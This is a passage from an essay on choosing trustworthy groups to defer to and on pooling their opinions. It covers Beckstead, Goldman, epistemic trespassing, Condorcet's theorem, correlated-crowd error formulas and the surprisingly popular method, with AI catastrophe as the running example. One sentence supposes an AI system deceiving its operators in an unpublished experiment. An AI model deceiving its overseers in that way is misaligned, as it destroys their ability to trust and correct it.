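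Yudkowsky was right, however, that the rule is vague. Dai thought the essay meant leading experts, Yudkowsky thought it favoured asking Schneier, and Beckstead meant Ivy League graduates. Beckstead agreed that nobody could derive his answer mechanically from the rules. Fixing the indicators in advance helps little if people can interpret them this differently.

### Belief in God

Belief in God is a useful test of Beckstead's claim that the choice of group rarely matters, because several groups have answered surveys about it. Most of the survey figures come from *Is my view contrarian?*, in which Muehlhauser asks whether his atheism is contrarian. Beckstead gives the figure for the National Academy of Sciences, whose members are among the most distinguished scientists in the United States.

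| Group | What its members believe |
|---|---|
| People in general | 2% are atheists |
| National Academy of Sciences members who answered a 1998 survey | 7% believe in God |
| Physicists and astronomers | 71% or 77.9% do not believe, depending on the survey |
| Philosophers | 14.6% are theists, 72.8% atheists, 12.6% other |
| Specialists in arguments about God's existence | Most are theists (Muehlhauser gives no percentage) |

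A person with no information of her own might set her probability that God exists to the proportion of believers in her chosen group. That would give her up to 98% if she used people in general, about 15% if she used philosophers and 7% if she used the Academy. Using specialists in the arguments would put her above 50%. Giving equal weight to the public, the philosophers and the Academy produces about 40%, and dropping the public reduces this to about 11%. Small changes to a group matter much less. Among metaphysicians, 73.7% are atheists, almost the same as for philosophers as a whole.

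The specialists know the arguments best, but, as with AI, people who already believe are the most likely to specialise. Muehlhauser also notes that most scholars who specialise in Allah's existence believe that Allah is the one true God, while most who specialise in Yahweh's existence believe the same of Yahweh. If these beliefs contradict each other, as he thinks they do, most specialists in at least one of the two fields are wrong.

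Academy members do well on Beckstead's indicators, but Yudkowsky asked who had decided that theirs was the most elite and informed opinion about God. An ordinary person might instead name prestigious academies of theologians, or the Catholic Church. The objection is serious for Beckstead because he wants indicators that many people would accept.

Beckstead thinks his framework probably does not recommend belief in God. He thinks the most trustworthy people are more likely than others to be atheists, though he concedes that scientists may not be representative of trustworthy people. Believers disagree so much about what a higher power is that they may not all be talking about the same thing. In his experience, people don't try very hard to be right about religion, social pressure does more to keep people religious than to keep them atheist, and believers become atheists more often than the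 reverse. He concludes that most believers should be much less confident, that atheists who haven't tried hard to be right should be modest, and that people who show strong signs of having thought carefully can be fairly sure God doesn't exist.

He admits that these points rest largely on his own experience and feel "uncomfortably close to lousy contrarian excuses". They also all support a conclusion he seems to have held already. Someone with different experiences could make a similar list in favour of belief, so the example shows how easily a person can adjust the group until it agrees with her, even when trying to be fair.

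### Prestige and expertise

Robin Hanson doubts that elites earn their position by being right. In *Experts Versus Elites*, he argues that experts are the people who know the most about particular topics, while elites are selected mostly for prestige, which comes from money, looks, fame, charm, wit and positions of power. Elites like to present their opinions as summaries of what experts have found, but Hanson thinks they often overrule the experts, especially on topics with strong moral overtones. Early in the pandemic, he says, elites formed their opinions by talking among themselves, and when they changed their minds, the experts usually gave in quickly and pretended to have agreed all along.

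Hanson says the public encourages this, because audiences enjoy hearing panellists discuss subjects they know little about and readers love columnists who give opinions on everything, even though news reporters are more accurate on average. Scientists who win a Nobel Prize often start to philosophise and write opinion pieces, which he interprets as an attempt to join the elite. His evidence is mainly familiar examples. His only numbers are comment counts for his own research on aliens, which attracted fewer than ten comments when he published it as a technical paper but between 108 and 205 at each of three places where better-known commentators discussed it. That comparison is weak evidence, because those commentators had large audiences.

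If Hanson is even partly right, some of Beckstead's indicators are worse than others. Wide acceptance as an intellectual authority is nearly the definition of prestige, and heads of state get their jobs from voters, parties or armies, which don't mainly reward accurate beliefs. Success in a field that rewards good prediction is a better sign, because traders and insurers lose money when they are wrong, even if they are charming. Prestige also weakens the comparison with PageRank, because if people link to whoever is famous, counting links measures fame. In *Experts vs. Elites*, an episode of the podcast Minds Almost Meeting, Hanson notes that other experts usually judge whether someone is an expert, but a generalist commenting on AI catastrophe often has no comparable judges.

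### How an outsider can judge competence

In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asks how a novice could justifiably trust one of two disagreeing experts more than the other. The novice can't use her own opinion of the subject, because she has none or doesn't trust it. Goldman considers five kinds of evidence she might use: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, other experts' appraisals of the two (including their credentials), signs of interests or bias, and track records.

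When two experts disagree, a novice usually cannot check their premises, but she may notice that one always has an answer to the other's objections, while the other has none. Goldman accepts this as a sign of greater expertise, but warns that a polished speaker can give the same impression. Beckstead shows how misleading the sign can be with the example of a debate between the world's smartest creationist and an ordinary high school student who believes in evolution. The student would lose badly, but he should hardly change his mind.

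Agreement from other experts is useful only if they are at least partly independent. Goldman demonstrates this with Bayes' rule. Let H be a claim, and let X and Y stand for the facts that two experts believe it. The likelihood ratio for their agreement is

P(X and Y | H) / P(X and Y | not-H) = [P(X | H) / P(X | not-H)] × [P(Y | X and H) / P(Y | X and not-H)]

If one expert is four times as likely to believe H when it is true as when it is false, the first bracket equals 4. If a second expert copies her 80% of the time whether she is right or wrong, the second bracket equals 1, so his agreement adds no evidence. If he would agree with her 80% of the time when she is right but only 40% when she is wrong, the second bracket equals 2, and the combined ratio rises to 8. So when ten eminent people take their opinion of AI from the same book, their agreement adds little to the evidence provided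 by the author's opinion.

Credentials and appraisals have a similar weakness, since they depend on the judgment of established experts. Interests are often easier to discover. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs that found unfavourable conclusions in 38% of the reports sponsored by non-profit organisations and 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. A bias shared by an entire field is much harder for an outsider to detect.

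Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence. Ordinary people today cannot predict whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a particular day in 2130, but anyone standing there on the day will know. Someone who repeatedly makes such predictions correctly must have knowledge that others lack, and a novice can recognise this without understanding the method. Nobody can build such a record on human extinction, so a person choosing generalists to ask about AI can only look at how well they have predicted other things.

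Goldman's critics doubt that novices can use even these criteria reliably. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* gives the example of someone who distrusts an expert because of his financial interests but cannot tell whether a rival expert's interests are less compromising. Duijf (2021), in *Should one trust experts?*, presents a model in which it can be practically infeasible or even logically impossible to find out how competent an expert is and how far his interests match one's own. These objections matter most when the candidates look similar, since a novice can still distinguish a person who has made hundreds of scored predictions from one who has made none.

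### Judging outside one's field

Consulting a generalist about AI means trusting that the judgment he showed elsewhere will carry over. Ballantyne (2018) gives reasons to doubt this in *Epistemic Trespassing*. An epistemic trespasser is an expert who passes judgment in a field where he lacks competence. Ballantyne's main example is Linus Pauling, who won one Nobel Prize for chemistry and another for activism against atomic weapons. Pauling later claimed that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer and cure the common cold. When medical researchers ran studies and concluded that the treatment didn't work, he accused them of fraud and careless science.

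Pauling would have scored very highly on most of Beckstead's indicators. People following Beckstead's procedure would still have avoided Pauling's medical mistake, because trustworthy people generally defer to doctors about medicine. When a question has no expert field, there is no profession to correct an eminent person's error.

Ballantyne says that an expert needs both enough of a field's evidence and enough skill to evaluate it. Many questions are "hybridized", meaning that a reliable answer needs evidence or skills from more than one field. What killed the dinosaurs, for example, is a question for palaeontologists, geologists, climatologists and oceanographers. Whether AI will cause a catastrophe is also a hybridized question, so nearly everyone who answers it confidently is trespassing on a field where they lack the evidence or skills to judge. This includes AI researchers when they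 predict how governments will behave. Trespassing is therefore a reason for both specialists and generalists to be less confident, but not by itself a reason to prefer specialists.

A generalist's natural defence is that good judgment transfers between subjects. Ballantyne finds the evidence for this discouraging when the subjects are far apart. In one experiment, people solved a brain-teaser about medicine but failed when the same problem was about warfare. In another, Samuel Wineburg gave professional historians and high school students conflicting documents about the Battle of Lexington in the American Revolution. The specialists in American history did better than the other historians, but the historians as a group did better than the students. General skill in evaluating documents probably helped, but a historian reading about an unfamiliar battle is much closer to their own field than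 a chief executive trying to judge how machines acquire goals.

Ballantyne adds that advice such as "consider both sides" is hard to follow without the background knowledge to identify the other side. Trespassers also tend not to notice their mistakes, since recognising a good answer takes much the same knowledge as producing one. He suspects that most important questions require some trespassing, and suggests doing it with colleagues from the other fields.

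Levy and Varley are less strict in *Mind the guardrails*. They think trespassers have the relevant skills and evidence more often than most philosophers have recognised. But they require trespassers to have a refined sense of how and to whom to defer, which is close to what Beckstead hopes trustworthy people already have. Anyone choosing generalists can look for this quality directly. A generalist who has questioned several kinds of specialist about AI, and can explain where they disagree, deserves more weight than an equally eminent person who has relied on their own impression.

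### Choosing people by past accuracy

If track records are the best evidence of competence, one could choose people by their accuracy and ignore their eminence. The psychologists Mannes, Soll and Larrick studied a version of this in *The wisdom of select crowds* (2014). When people estimate something like next quarter's unemployment rate, the average of their estimates usually beats most of the individual ones. It often also beats the estimate of the person who seems most knowledgeable, which is a further reason not to rely on reputation. A select crowd is the few judges who rank highest on some sign of ability, such as accuracy on recent questions. Averaging only their estimates is a compromise between averaging everyone's and trusting one person's. In economic forecasts and laboratory judgment tasks, select crowds did better than the whole crowd.

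This method has an important advantage over Beckstead's indicators, because people who disagree about much else can agree on who made the most accurate predictions. But it needs judges who have made predictions on similar questions whose answers are now known. Economists who forecast unemployment find out every quarter how well they did. For AI catastrophe, one would have to choose people by their accuracy on related questions, such as how fast AI will improve or how governments will respond to a new technology, and hope that the skill transfers.

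A very small group also lacks the breadth that Beckstead wanted. If the five most accurate forecasters learned their methods from one another, they may make the same mistake about a question unlike any they have faced. Beckstead's 300 eminent people are less likely to share one mistake, but there is much less evidence that any of them predicts well.

### What a selection rule must satisfy

An acceptable rule must be set before one knows what the candidates think about the question, and it must be specific enough for a stranger to apply. "The smartest people I know" is too vague, and so is "the best Ivy League graduates" unless someone defines "best". "Everyone who finished in the top 2% of a particular forecasting tournament" is specific enough. So is "the chief executives of the 100 largest companies", although it may be a poor rule for other reasons.

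People on both sides of the dispute should also be able to accept the indicators without giving up their position. Someone who fears AI and someone who thinks the fear is absurd can both agree that a record of accurate forecasts is a good sign. The second person won't agree to count only people who have "taken the arguments seriously" if in practice this means people who found them convincing. Requiring people to have read the main arguments is fairer, but it still favours those who thought the subject worth reading about.

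The indicators must be evidence of accuracy, preferably on questions close to the one at issue. Scored forecasts therefore count for more than a business career, and a business career counts for more than fame. The rule should also select people who formed their opinions in different ways, and it must select people whose opinions one can find out. A smaller group that answers detailed questions may be more useful than 300 eminent people whose views one has to imagine.

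Several rules will meet these conditions. Beckstead lists the effect of choosing other reasonable standards as an open problem for his framework, and the surveys about God suggest the effect can be large. A person should therefore consult more than one acceptable group. If scored forecasters put the chance of AI catastrophe at 1% and a broad group of scientists puts it at 10%, she has no good reason to treat either figure as the judgment of trustworthy people, and her own estimate should reflect the disagreement.

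## What pooling opinions corrects and what it cannot

The average of a group's answers is usually more accurate than a typical member's answer, because the members' separate errors partly cancel. Errors that the members share don't cancel, and people who think about AI catastrophe probably share many of them.

### Splitting the difference between two peers

Lewis explains the benefit of averaging with two epistemic peers, Adam and Beatrice, who disagree about whether a tree is an oak. They have shared everything they know about it, but Adam still puts the probability at 80% and Beatrice at 40%. Oliver knows only these two numbers and that Adam and Beatrice are equally reliable. He has no reason to favour either of them, so he should settle on 60%. Lewis argues that if they disagreed like this about 10,000 trees, Oliver would make smaller errors by averaging than by leaning towards one of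 them. Adam and Beatrice also know that they are peers, so they should reason as Oliver does.

Scoring each probability by its squared distance from the truth, which is 1 if the tree is an oak and 0 if it isn't, shows the gain. If it is an oak, Adam scores 0.04 and Beatrice 0.36, which averages 0.20, while Oliver's 60% scores 0.16. If it isn't, they average 0.40 and Oliver scores 0.36. Either way, Oliver does 0.04 better than he would on average by picking one of them at random. He does worse than whichever of them was closer to the truth, but nobody knows in advance who that will be.

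Lewis argues that averaging doesn't throw away Adam's evidence, such as the shape of the leaves, though Adam may feel that it does. Adam's 80% already summarises that evidence, so he would count it twice if he adjusted the average towards his own reading. If Oliver knew that Adam's probabilities were always too high, he could correct for it, but if he knows nothing about either person's bias, his best guess stays in the middle. When the two are not peers, the answer should move towards the better judge. If one is far more reliable, as an atomic clock is than a sundial, the other should simply adopt the better judge's answer.

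Lewis suggests averaging people's judgments, as scientists average several readings from a crude thermometer. If guesses scatter independently around the truth, the typical error of the average equals the typical error of one guess divided by the square root of the number of guesses. Averaging ten people's guesses cuts the error to about a third, and averaging a hundred cuts it to a tenth.

### Condorcet's theorem

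The French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet proved a similar result for yes-or-no votes in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* sets out his two assumptions: every voter has the same probability, above one half, of being right, and voters are right or wrong independently of one another. Under these assumptions, the majority in a larger (odd-numbered) group is more likely to be right, and its reliability approaches certainty as the group grows. If each voter is right 60% of the time, the majority in a group of 11 is right about 75% of the time, and in a group of 101 about 98%. If each voter is right only 40% of the time, larger groups do worse, and the majority in a group of 101 is right about 2% of the time.

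Voters also differ in ability, so enlarging a group can make it less accurate. A majority of three people who are each right 80% of the time is right about 90% of the time. Adding two people who are each right only 55% of the time lowers this to about 85%. Beckstead's preference for a large group therefore conflicts with his preference for a trustworthy one whenever the extra members are much less reliable.

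Independence is the harder assumption to satisfy. A secret ballot stops voters from influencing one another, but it doesn't make their errors independent, because they may all have heard the same lying witness. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) call voter independence "notoriously violated" and prove a more modest theorem. It assumes that votes are independent only after accounting for everything that influences several voters at once, such as shared evidence. It also allows voters to do worse than chance when that evidence is misleading, provided the evidence helps more often than it misleads. Under these assumptions, larger groups are still more reliable, but they never become infallible. If the shared evidence is misleading on a fifth of such questions and helpful on the rest, even an enormous group will be wrong a fifth of the time.

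Condorcet's theorem also applies only to questions that have a correct answer. A vote on whether AI is "dangerous" doesn't meet this condition, because voters may have different levels of concern in mind, and each level needs its own question. Questions about probability require numerical answers, which a majority vote cannot combine.

### How much a crowd is worth

Suppose n people estimate the same quantity. On questions of this kind, their estimates are too high or too low by b on average, each person's estimate varies around that average with a standard deviation of σ, and the correlation between any two people's errors is ρ. The expected squared error of their average is

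b² + σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n

The first term is the shared bias, which averaging does not change. The second is the variance of the average. The variance of the sum of n estimates has n terms of σ², one for each person, and n(n − 1) terms of ρσ², one for each ordered pair of people. Dividing the total by n² gives the second term. It shrinks to σ²/n when ρ is 0, as with the thermometers, but never falls below ρσ² when ρ is positive.

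For example, suppose people estimate how many years it will take machines to learn some job, with a bias of 10 years, an individual spread of 20 years and a correlation of 0.3 between their errors. With a hundred people, the second term is 400 × 30.7/100, or 122.8. Adding the squared bias of 100 gives 222.8, and the typical error is the square root of that, about 14.9 years. The table compares this with groups of other sizes and with people whose errors are independent.

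| Number of people | Typical error if ρ = 0 | Typical error if ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.4 years | 22.4 years |
| 10 | 11.8 years | 15.7 years |
| 100 | 10.2 years | 14.9 years |
| No limit | 10.0 years | 14.8 years |

*Why Are Experts Correlated?* gives a formula for how many independent judges a correlated group is worth, n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the number of judges and ρ is the correlation between them. In this example, a hundred people are worth about 3.3 independent ones, and nearly all the benefit comes from the first ten. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, likewise found that dependent sources are equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones, and that their precision has an upper bound.

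*How the wisdom of crowds, and of the crowd within, are affected* reports a similar pattern in measured data, using averages of estimates from different people and of repeated estimates from the same person. It describes the squared error as one constant divided by the number of estimates, plus a second constant that averaging more estimates does not reduce.

A lone reasoner with no bias would beat the hundred people only if her spread were below 14.9 years, about three-quarters of a typical member's. If she shared the group's bias, her spread would have to be below 11.1 years. Without feedback on the question, few people can know that they meet either condition, so most should expect to do worse alone.

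She can also average her estimate with the group's. If her typical error equals the group's 14.9 years, and her errors are unbiased and unrelated to theirs, averaging reduces the error to about 10.6 years. This is a problem for Lewis's rule that one's own impression should count no more than any other peer's. If the hundred people are only as informative as 3.3 independent ones, an independent peer should get far more than 1/101 of the weight. Even if her typical error is as large as each of theirs, the weight that minimises the variance is nearly a quarter. But she probably reads what they read, so she is less independent than she thinks.

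According to *The Wisdom of Small Crowds* (2012), less expert but independent judges can also do better than a smarter panel whose members make the same mistakes. In an invented example that ignores bias, the average estimate of ten specialists with a spread of 15 years and a correlation of 0.6 would have a typical error of 12 years. For ten generalists with a spread of 25 years and a correlation of 0.1, the typical error would be about 10.9 years. Nobody has measured such correlations for AI catastrophe, but the example shows why the pooled estimate of specialists who all trained together may be less accurate than their knowledge suggests.

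### Why people make the same mistakes on unowned questions

When a question has an expert field, the field's members keep collecting their own measurements, so some of their errors are independent. Hardly anyone collects measurements on a question that has no field. Most people with an opinion about AI catastrophe got it from the same newspapers and the same few well-known arguments. If those arguments leave out something important, most readers will miss it too.

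Fear of seeming odd also pushes people's stated opinions in the same direction. A senior official who suspects that AI could kill everyone may say less than she thinks because she expects colleagues to laugh. If many officials do this, their stated estimates of the risk will be too low on average, and asking more officials won't help. In an organisation devoted to AI safety, a person may face similar disapproval for saying that the danger is negligible. Drawing a group from several such circles may cancel some of this bias, but only if the pressures run in opposite directions.

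People also copy one another, which makes their errors more alike. Beckstead observes in *Common sense as a prior* that regular people often hold much the same opinions as very smart people, and suggests this may be because many of them copy the most trustworthy people. Suppose a hundred people each adopt a famous columnist's opinion half the time and otherwise judge independently. If they are all as reliable as he is, the correlation between any two of them is 0.25 (the chance that both copied him), so their hundred opinions are worth about four independent ones.

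Lewis puts the probability that God exists at about 10%, even though most people believe in God. One of his reasons is that people don't form this belief independently, as they do when they guess the number of sweets in a jar.

Discussion gives people evidence and arguments that only some of them had before, which should improve their individual judgments, but it also makes their errors more alike. A pollster who wants both independent judgments and better-informed ones can ask people for estimates before they talk and again afterwards.

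### Counting the same opinion twice

People who defer can distort the average for everyone else. In Lewis's example, Beatrice moves from 40% to 60% after hearing Adam's 80%, but Adam doesn't move. Charlie then reaches 40% on his own. The average of their three initial opinions is about 53%, but if Charlie averages the 80% and 60% he hears with his own 40%, he gets 60%. Adam's opinion is counted one and a half times, once directly and half again through Beatrice.

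The error gets worse as the group grows. Suppose a fourth person also reaches 40% on her own, hears 80%, 60% and 60%, and averages them with her own figure. She gets 60%, and so will everyone after her who does the same. In a group of a hundred, 99 people will report 60%, although all 99 reached 40% on their own. The average of the hundred impressions would be 40.4%. An outsider would see near-unanimous support for 60%, which nobody reached independently.

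Lewis's remedy is for people to publish their impressions, which others can safely average, and to use their all-things-considered credences mostly for their own decisions. For example, Beatrice would tell Charlie that her impression was 40% but that she was acting on 60%.

This works only if people can separate the view they would hold on their own from the view they hold after hearing others. A person who has spent years among colleagues worried about AI may not know what she would have thought without them. Most survey respondents give a single number without being told which view to report, and a politician asked about AI on television is unlikely to offer both. Someone pooling published opinions should therefore be somewhat suspicious of close agreement, especially if the people who agree have been listening to one another.

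### Rules for combining probabilities

Beckstead has no settled view on how to aggregate opinions. He suspects that straight averages give too much weight to cranks, so he suggests removing some outliers or giving them less weight. He thinks sophisticated voting methods may serve as rough guides for decisions. He does no calculations with his framework, so the choice of method has not mattered much to him. But the choice can matter a lot for small probabilities. Suppose five people put the chance of AI catastrophe at 0.1%, 1%, 2%, 5% and 60%. The mean is 13.6%, the median is 2%, and the mean after dropping the highest and lowest answers is 2.7%.

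*Getting more wisdom from the crowd* describes a simple mean as reasonable when the person combining the judgments knows little about the judges. In the example, the mean is the right answer if one of the five people has assessed the evidence correctly and each is equally likely to be that person. The 60% estimate should then get a fifth of the weight, even if it looks strange to the others.

The median is better than the mean when an extreme answer is more likely to come from carelessness or a wish to shock than from knowledge. It also suits quantities that people misjudge by a factor rather than by a fixed amount. In an example from *Useful Statistical Biases*, a jar holds 850 jelly beans, and guesses of 425 and 1,700 are each wrong by a factor of two. The higher guess misses by twice as many beans, so the mean of the two, 1,062.5, is too high. People may misjudge the probabilities of rare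 disasters in the same way. But the median ignores how far the minority's answers are from the majority's. If 60 people with no information say 1%, and 40 people with good evidence say 30%, the median is still 1%.

Trimming has a similar weakness and isn't neutral when most answers are close to zero. Dropping the lowest of the five estimates raises the mean from 13.6% to 17%, while dropping the highest lowers it to about 2%. Anyone who wants to remove cranks should identify them by something other than their answer, such as a record of careless claims on other subjects. Otherwise, they may just remove the people who worry about AI. Past accuracy on similar questions, where available, is a better reason to give some people more weight.

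Sometimes the right answer is more extreme than anyone's estimate. Lewis borrows an example from Hal Finney in which two coins are flipped out of sight. You learn that the first is heads and another person learns that the second is heads, so each of you gives a 50% chance that both are. When you hear each other's estimates, you should both move to 100%, because the other person would have said 0% if their coin had landed tails. The average, 50%, is wrong because you each have different evidence.

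Forecasters sometimes push an average away from 50% because the people being averaged may hold different evidence. Suppose two people start at 50%, and separate, independent pieces of evidence bring each of them to 70%. By Bayes' rule, someone with both pieces should be at about 84%. If the two had seen the same piece of evidence, the average should stay at 70%.

For rare events, pushing a pooled forecast away from 50% can move it in the wrong direction. Suppose two people both start with a 1% chance of AI catastrophe, and each moves to 5% because of independent evidence. Each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by about 5.2, so someone with both should be at about 22%. A rule that pushes away from 50% by squaring the odds would instead turn their 5% into about 0.3%. The forecast should be pushed away from the starting probability, which people rarely report, and only to the extent that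 their evidence is independent. When nearly everyone has read the same arguments, there is little reason to push the forecast at all.

### Recovering what a minority knows

All these rules can lose the knowledge of a few well-informed people. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposes a way to recover it. People give their own answer and predict how others will answer. The researchers then select the answer that is more popular than people predicted.

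Choosing the answer that gets more votes than people predicted on average can correct a majority's mistake. The main example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes, because it is a large, historic city. A minority says no, probably because they know that the capital is Harrisburg. Weighting answers by confidence doesn't fix the mistake, because the two groups are about equally confident. But the people who say yes expect almost everyone to agree with them, while those who say no expect to be outnumbered. So "no" gets more votes than the average prediction, and the method selects it.

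Prelec and his co-authors explain why this should work with two possible worlds. Suppose that 60% of people would say yes if Philadelphia were not the capital, and 90% would say yes if it were. People know these percentages but not which world they live in, so they predict that between 60% and 90% will say yes. In the actual world only 60% say yes, fewer than predicted, so "no" is surprisingly popular.

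The method made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote on 490 items, which included state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions that dermatologists classified as benign or malignant, and the prices of artworks. The reduction was 48% on state capitals but only 14% on general knowledge.

The art prices show another way pooling fails. Both professionals and laypeople knew that expensive works are rare, so they tended to guess low when they didn't recognise one. That is reasonable for one person, but a vote counts the same background fact once for every voter. For a work worth $100,000, the average professional had a 30% chance of correctly saying it was worth more than $30,000, while a majority vote of the professionals was right only 10% of the time. A vote on AI catastrophe may have the same flaw, because many people start from the belief that predictions of doom usually fail.

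The "surprisingly popular" method has weaker results for events that haven't happened yet. Rutchick, Ross and colleagues (2020), in *Does the "surprisingly popular" method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?*, tested it on American football games, the 2018 US midterm elections and basketball games. The method was right 51.4% of the time among all participants in the football study, compared with 53.9% for a majority vote. Among those who did best on a football quiz, it was slightly ahead, at 60.2% to 59.0%. In the elections, it correctly called 91 of 110 races when the researchers used only people who had done well on a political quiz, and the majority called 87.5 (ties counted as half). When they instead used people who rated themselves extremely knowledgeable, the method called 79 and the majority 85. In the basketball study, whose participants were mostly enthusiasts, the method got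 67.3% right and the majority 65.9%.

An earlier football study had seemed more favourable to the surprisingly popular method, but Lee, Danileiko and Vi, in *Corrigendum for “Testing the Ability of the Surprisingly Popular Method to Predict NFL Games”*, reported a coding error. With the error fixed, the method correctly predicted 170 of 256 games, slightly fewer than a simple majority vote of the same participants did.

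Prelec and his colleagues say that their method can also handle questions whose answers nobody can verify, such as what would have happened under a different policy. The calculation needs no answer key, but researchers have been able to check its results only against known answers. Its advantage on future events was small and appeared mainly among people who knew the subject well. The method also cannot supply evidence that the respondents lack. At most, it selects the answer that best fits what they know between them.

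The assumption about predictions is also doubtful for AI catastrophe. People have some idea how many others would mistake Philadelphia for the capital, but nobody knows what share of informed people would be worried if the danger were real, or if it were not. Suppose 35% of a group say the chance of catastrophe is above 5%, but the group had predicted that only 20% would. The method would favor the worried minority's answer. Yet the prediction may have been too low because worried people had kept quiet at work, which has no bearing on whether they are right. The survey would still be worth doing because it would show how badly people misjudge one another's opinions, but it would be weak evidence about the danger itself.

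## Working out what they would think if they had your evidence

No way of pooling a group's opinions can take account of evidence the group has never seen, so Beckstead, in *Common sense as a prior*, defers to what people would think if they had his evidence, even though they may not think it yet. Like Elga's cloud-seeder, a researcher who has watched an AI system deceive its operators in an unpublished experiment shouldn't copy the estimates of people who don't know about the experiment.

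Beckstead also uses the hypothetical to answer people who point out that the most successful individuals often ignore conventional wisdom. He suspects, though he says he can't prove it, that they mostly depart from it in ways that trustworthy people would endorse if they had the same information. He adds that the gamblers who won the most and those who lost the most probably all took the biggest risks.

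The drawback is that a person following Beckstead's approach has to estimate a hypothetical opinion. A survey can measure what generalists think about AI today, but not what they would think after studying material that most of them have never read.

### How far to idealise the group

Muehlhauser adapted Beckstead's idea in *Is my view contrarian?* and called his version "mildly extrapolated elite opinion". He found "elite common sense" a confusing name for a method that already extrapolates people's views. The extrapolation is mild because you imagine only that the group has your evidence and is trying to be accurate, not that they know everything or can rewrite their own minds to reason better.

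Other writers imagine much more idealised conditions. Muehlhauser mentions the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who imagined unlimited discussion between free and equal people. Althaus (2003), in *The Impact of Information Effects*, quotes the political scientist Jane Mansbridge, who equates people's interests with the preferences they would have with perfect information, including what they would learn by living through the consequences of each choice.

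Asking what people with perfect information would believe about AI catastrophe doesn't help. They would have lived through the consequences and would know whether the catastrophe happened, so the question is the same as asking what is true. With mild extrapolation, you ask something you may have evidence about, such as how an experienced judge, with her usual habits and doubts, would react to a particular report.

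Lewis also wants to know what an ideal observer would believe, but he tries to infer it from real opinions. He imagines a population of ideal observers who all agree on a question. Each then loses some knowledge or judgment and forgets the original answer, and they end up disagreeing. If those who kept more of their abilities tend to give higher probabilities, the original answer was probably higher still. If the most capable disagree widely, everyone should be very unsure. This method works only where there is a visible trend and some agreement about who is most capable.

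Even with mild extrapolation, generalists might reach one conclusion after an hour with a summary and another after six months of reading. Muehlhauser lists both extrapolating people's opinions and weighing the results as unsolved problems. It seems reasonable to imagine the generalists spending about as much time on the question as they would on an important decision at work.

### Whose likelihood ratio counts

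In an exchange with Yudkowsky, Beckstead explained how his proposal changes the arithmetic of an update. Suppose trustworthy people put the odds of some claim at 1 to 100, or about 1%. You then make an observation and judge its likelihood ratio to be 100. The new odds are

(1/100) × 100 = 1

That is even odds, or 50%. But Beckstead rejects this calculation because you set the likelihood ratio by your own standards. He wants the ratio trustworthy people would grant. If they would grant only 5, the odds become 5 to 100, a probability of 5/105, or about 4.8%. If they had already counted the observation when they gave their odds, the answer stays at about 1%.

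The starting odds are the same in all three cases, so the results differ only because the evidence is given different weight. This is a problem for anyone thinking about AI catastrophe, because much of the evidence consists of arguments, and there is no agreed way to measure an argument's likelihood ratio.

You also can't easily tell whether people have already taken your evidence into account. Lewis warns that most people who think they have new evidence against a consensus are mistaken. The experts may know about it and consider it too weak to discuss, or it may be irrelevant. Generalists who have never read about AI can't have considered a specific argument about it, but they may have allowed for arguments of that kind. Someone who puts the chance of AI doom at 1% because clever arguments for doom usually fail has already allowed for hearing more of them.

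Beckstead tried the method on the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics. He began with a survey at a physics meeting, where many worlds got 18% of the votes of 33 physicists. He thought the arguments favoured many worlds, and people who impressed him tended to accept it. Together these seemed to justify multiplying the odds by between 5 and 30, which brought him to roughly 50% to 85%. Yudkowsky was content with this update but not sure he could accept what the essay advocated. Beckstead wasn't sure what his framework implied, and said he wouldn't be surprised if it required him to stay close to the physicists' distribution of answers.

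His doubt seems justified, because the factor came from his own reading of the arguments and from people who, as he admitted, shared his biases. The starting figure also depended on which poll he used. A commenter pointed to a poll at another conference, whose organiser was more sympathetic to many worlds, where 19 of 52 votes (about 37%) went to many worlds or a closely related view. Starting from that figure, the same factors would have given roughly 74% to 95%.

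### Trying to persuade people

Instead of guessing what trustworthy people would make of your evidence, you can show it to them. Beckstead recommends testing unusual views by trying to convince a broad coalition of impressive people, using only rational means. Whether you succeed is often good evidence of whether their standards support your view. Lewis gives similar advice to anyone who thinks she has evidence the experts lack. She should forecast what they would think after seeing it, adopt a suitably discounted version of that forecast, and then make the evidence public. If their views barely change, she should conclude that her evidence was weaker than she thought, and remember this next time.

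Beckstead thinks the test usually works even when the group is biased. He has had very little difficulty convincing people that a real bias, such as scope insensitivity (caring only slightly more about a problem when it affects many more people), was distorting their judgment. So a person who blames generalists' calm about AI on some bias should be able to convince them that they have it. This is probably too optimistic where people have a stake in the biased view, and Beckstead allows that entrenched religious and political opinions may be exceptions.

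Convincing someone is different from beating him in an argument. It is easier to tell whether you have convinced him, since both sides of an argument often think they won. And a person who loses an argument may be right not to change his mind, like the student in Beckstead's creationist example, who knows that someone could out-argue him whichever side he took. Beckstead's warning is mainly for the winner, who may resemble the creationist. Someone who has spent years on AI risk will out-argue almost any generalist, because she has heard the objections many times. If he can't answer her but remains unmoved, he may be responding as the student should. His opinion a month later, after he has talked to other people, is a better guide to what he would think if he had her evidence.

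How much you learn from persuading someone depends on how often people accept bad arguments. Suppose, with invented numbers, that careful people accept a sound case of this kind 60% of the time and an unsound but well-presented one 20% of the time. Persuading one of them then triples the odds that the case is sound, and failing to persuade one halves them. Ten people who hear the same presentation provide less evidence than ten independent tests would, because all ten may miss a serious objection that the speaker leaves out.

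It also matters whom one asks. A commenter under Beckstead's essay recalled exploring a mathematical analogy for six months and running it past several other mathematicians. The distinguished mathematician Don Zagier then found a crucial weakness in about 15 minutes. People don't know who the equivalent of Zagier is on a question with no expert field, so the case may have satisfied many capable people without reaching anyone who could see its flaw.

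The persuader should also record exactly what people came to accept. Beckstead believes that anyone with a really great unconventional idea can convince a reasonable share of trustworthy people that it is worth trying. That is a much lower standard than convincing them it is true, and on AI it may require only that they agree the risk deserves study.

### Conclusions or reasons

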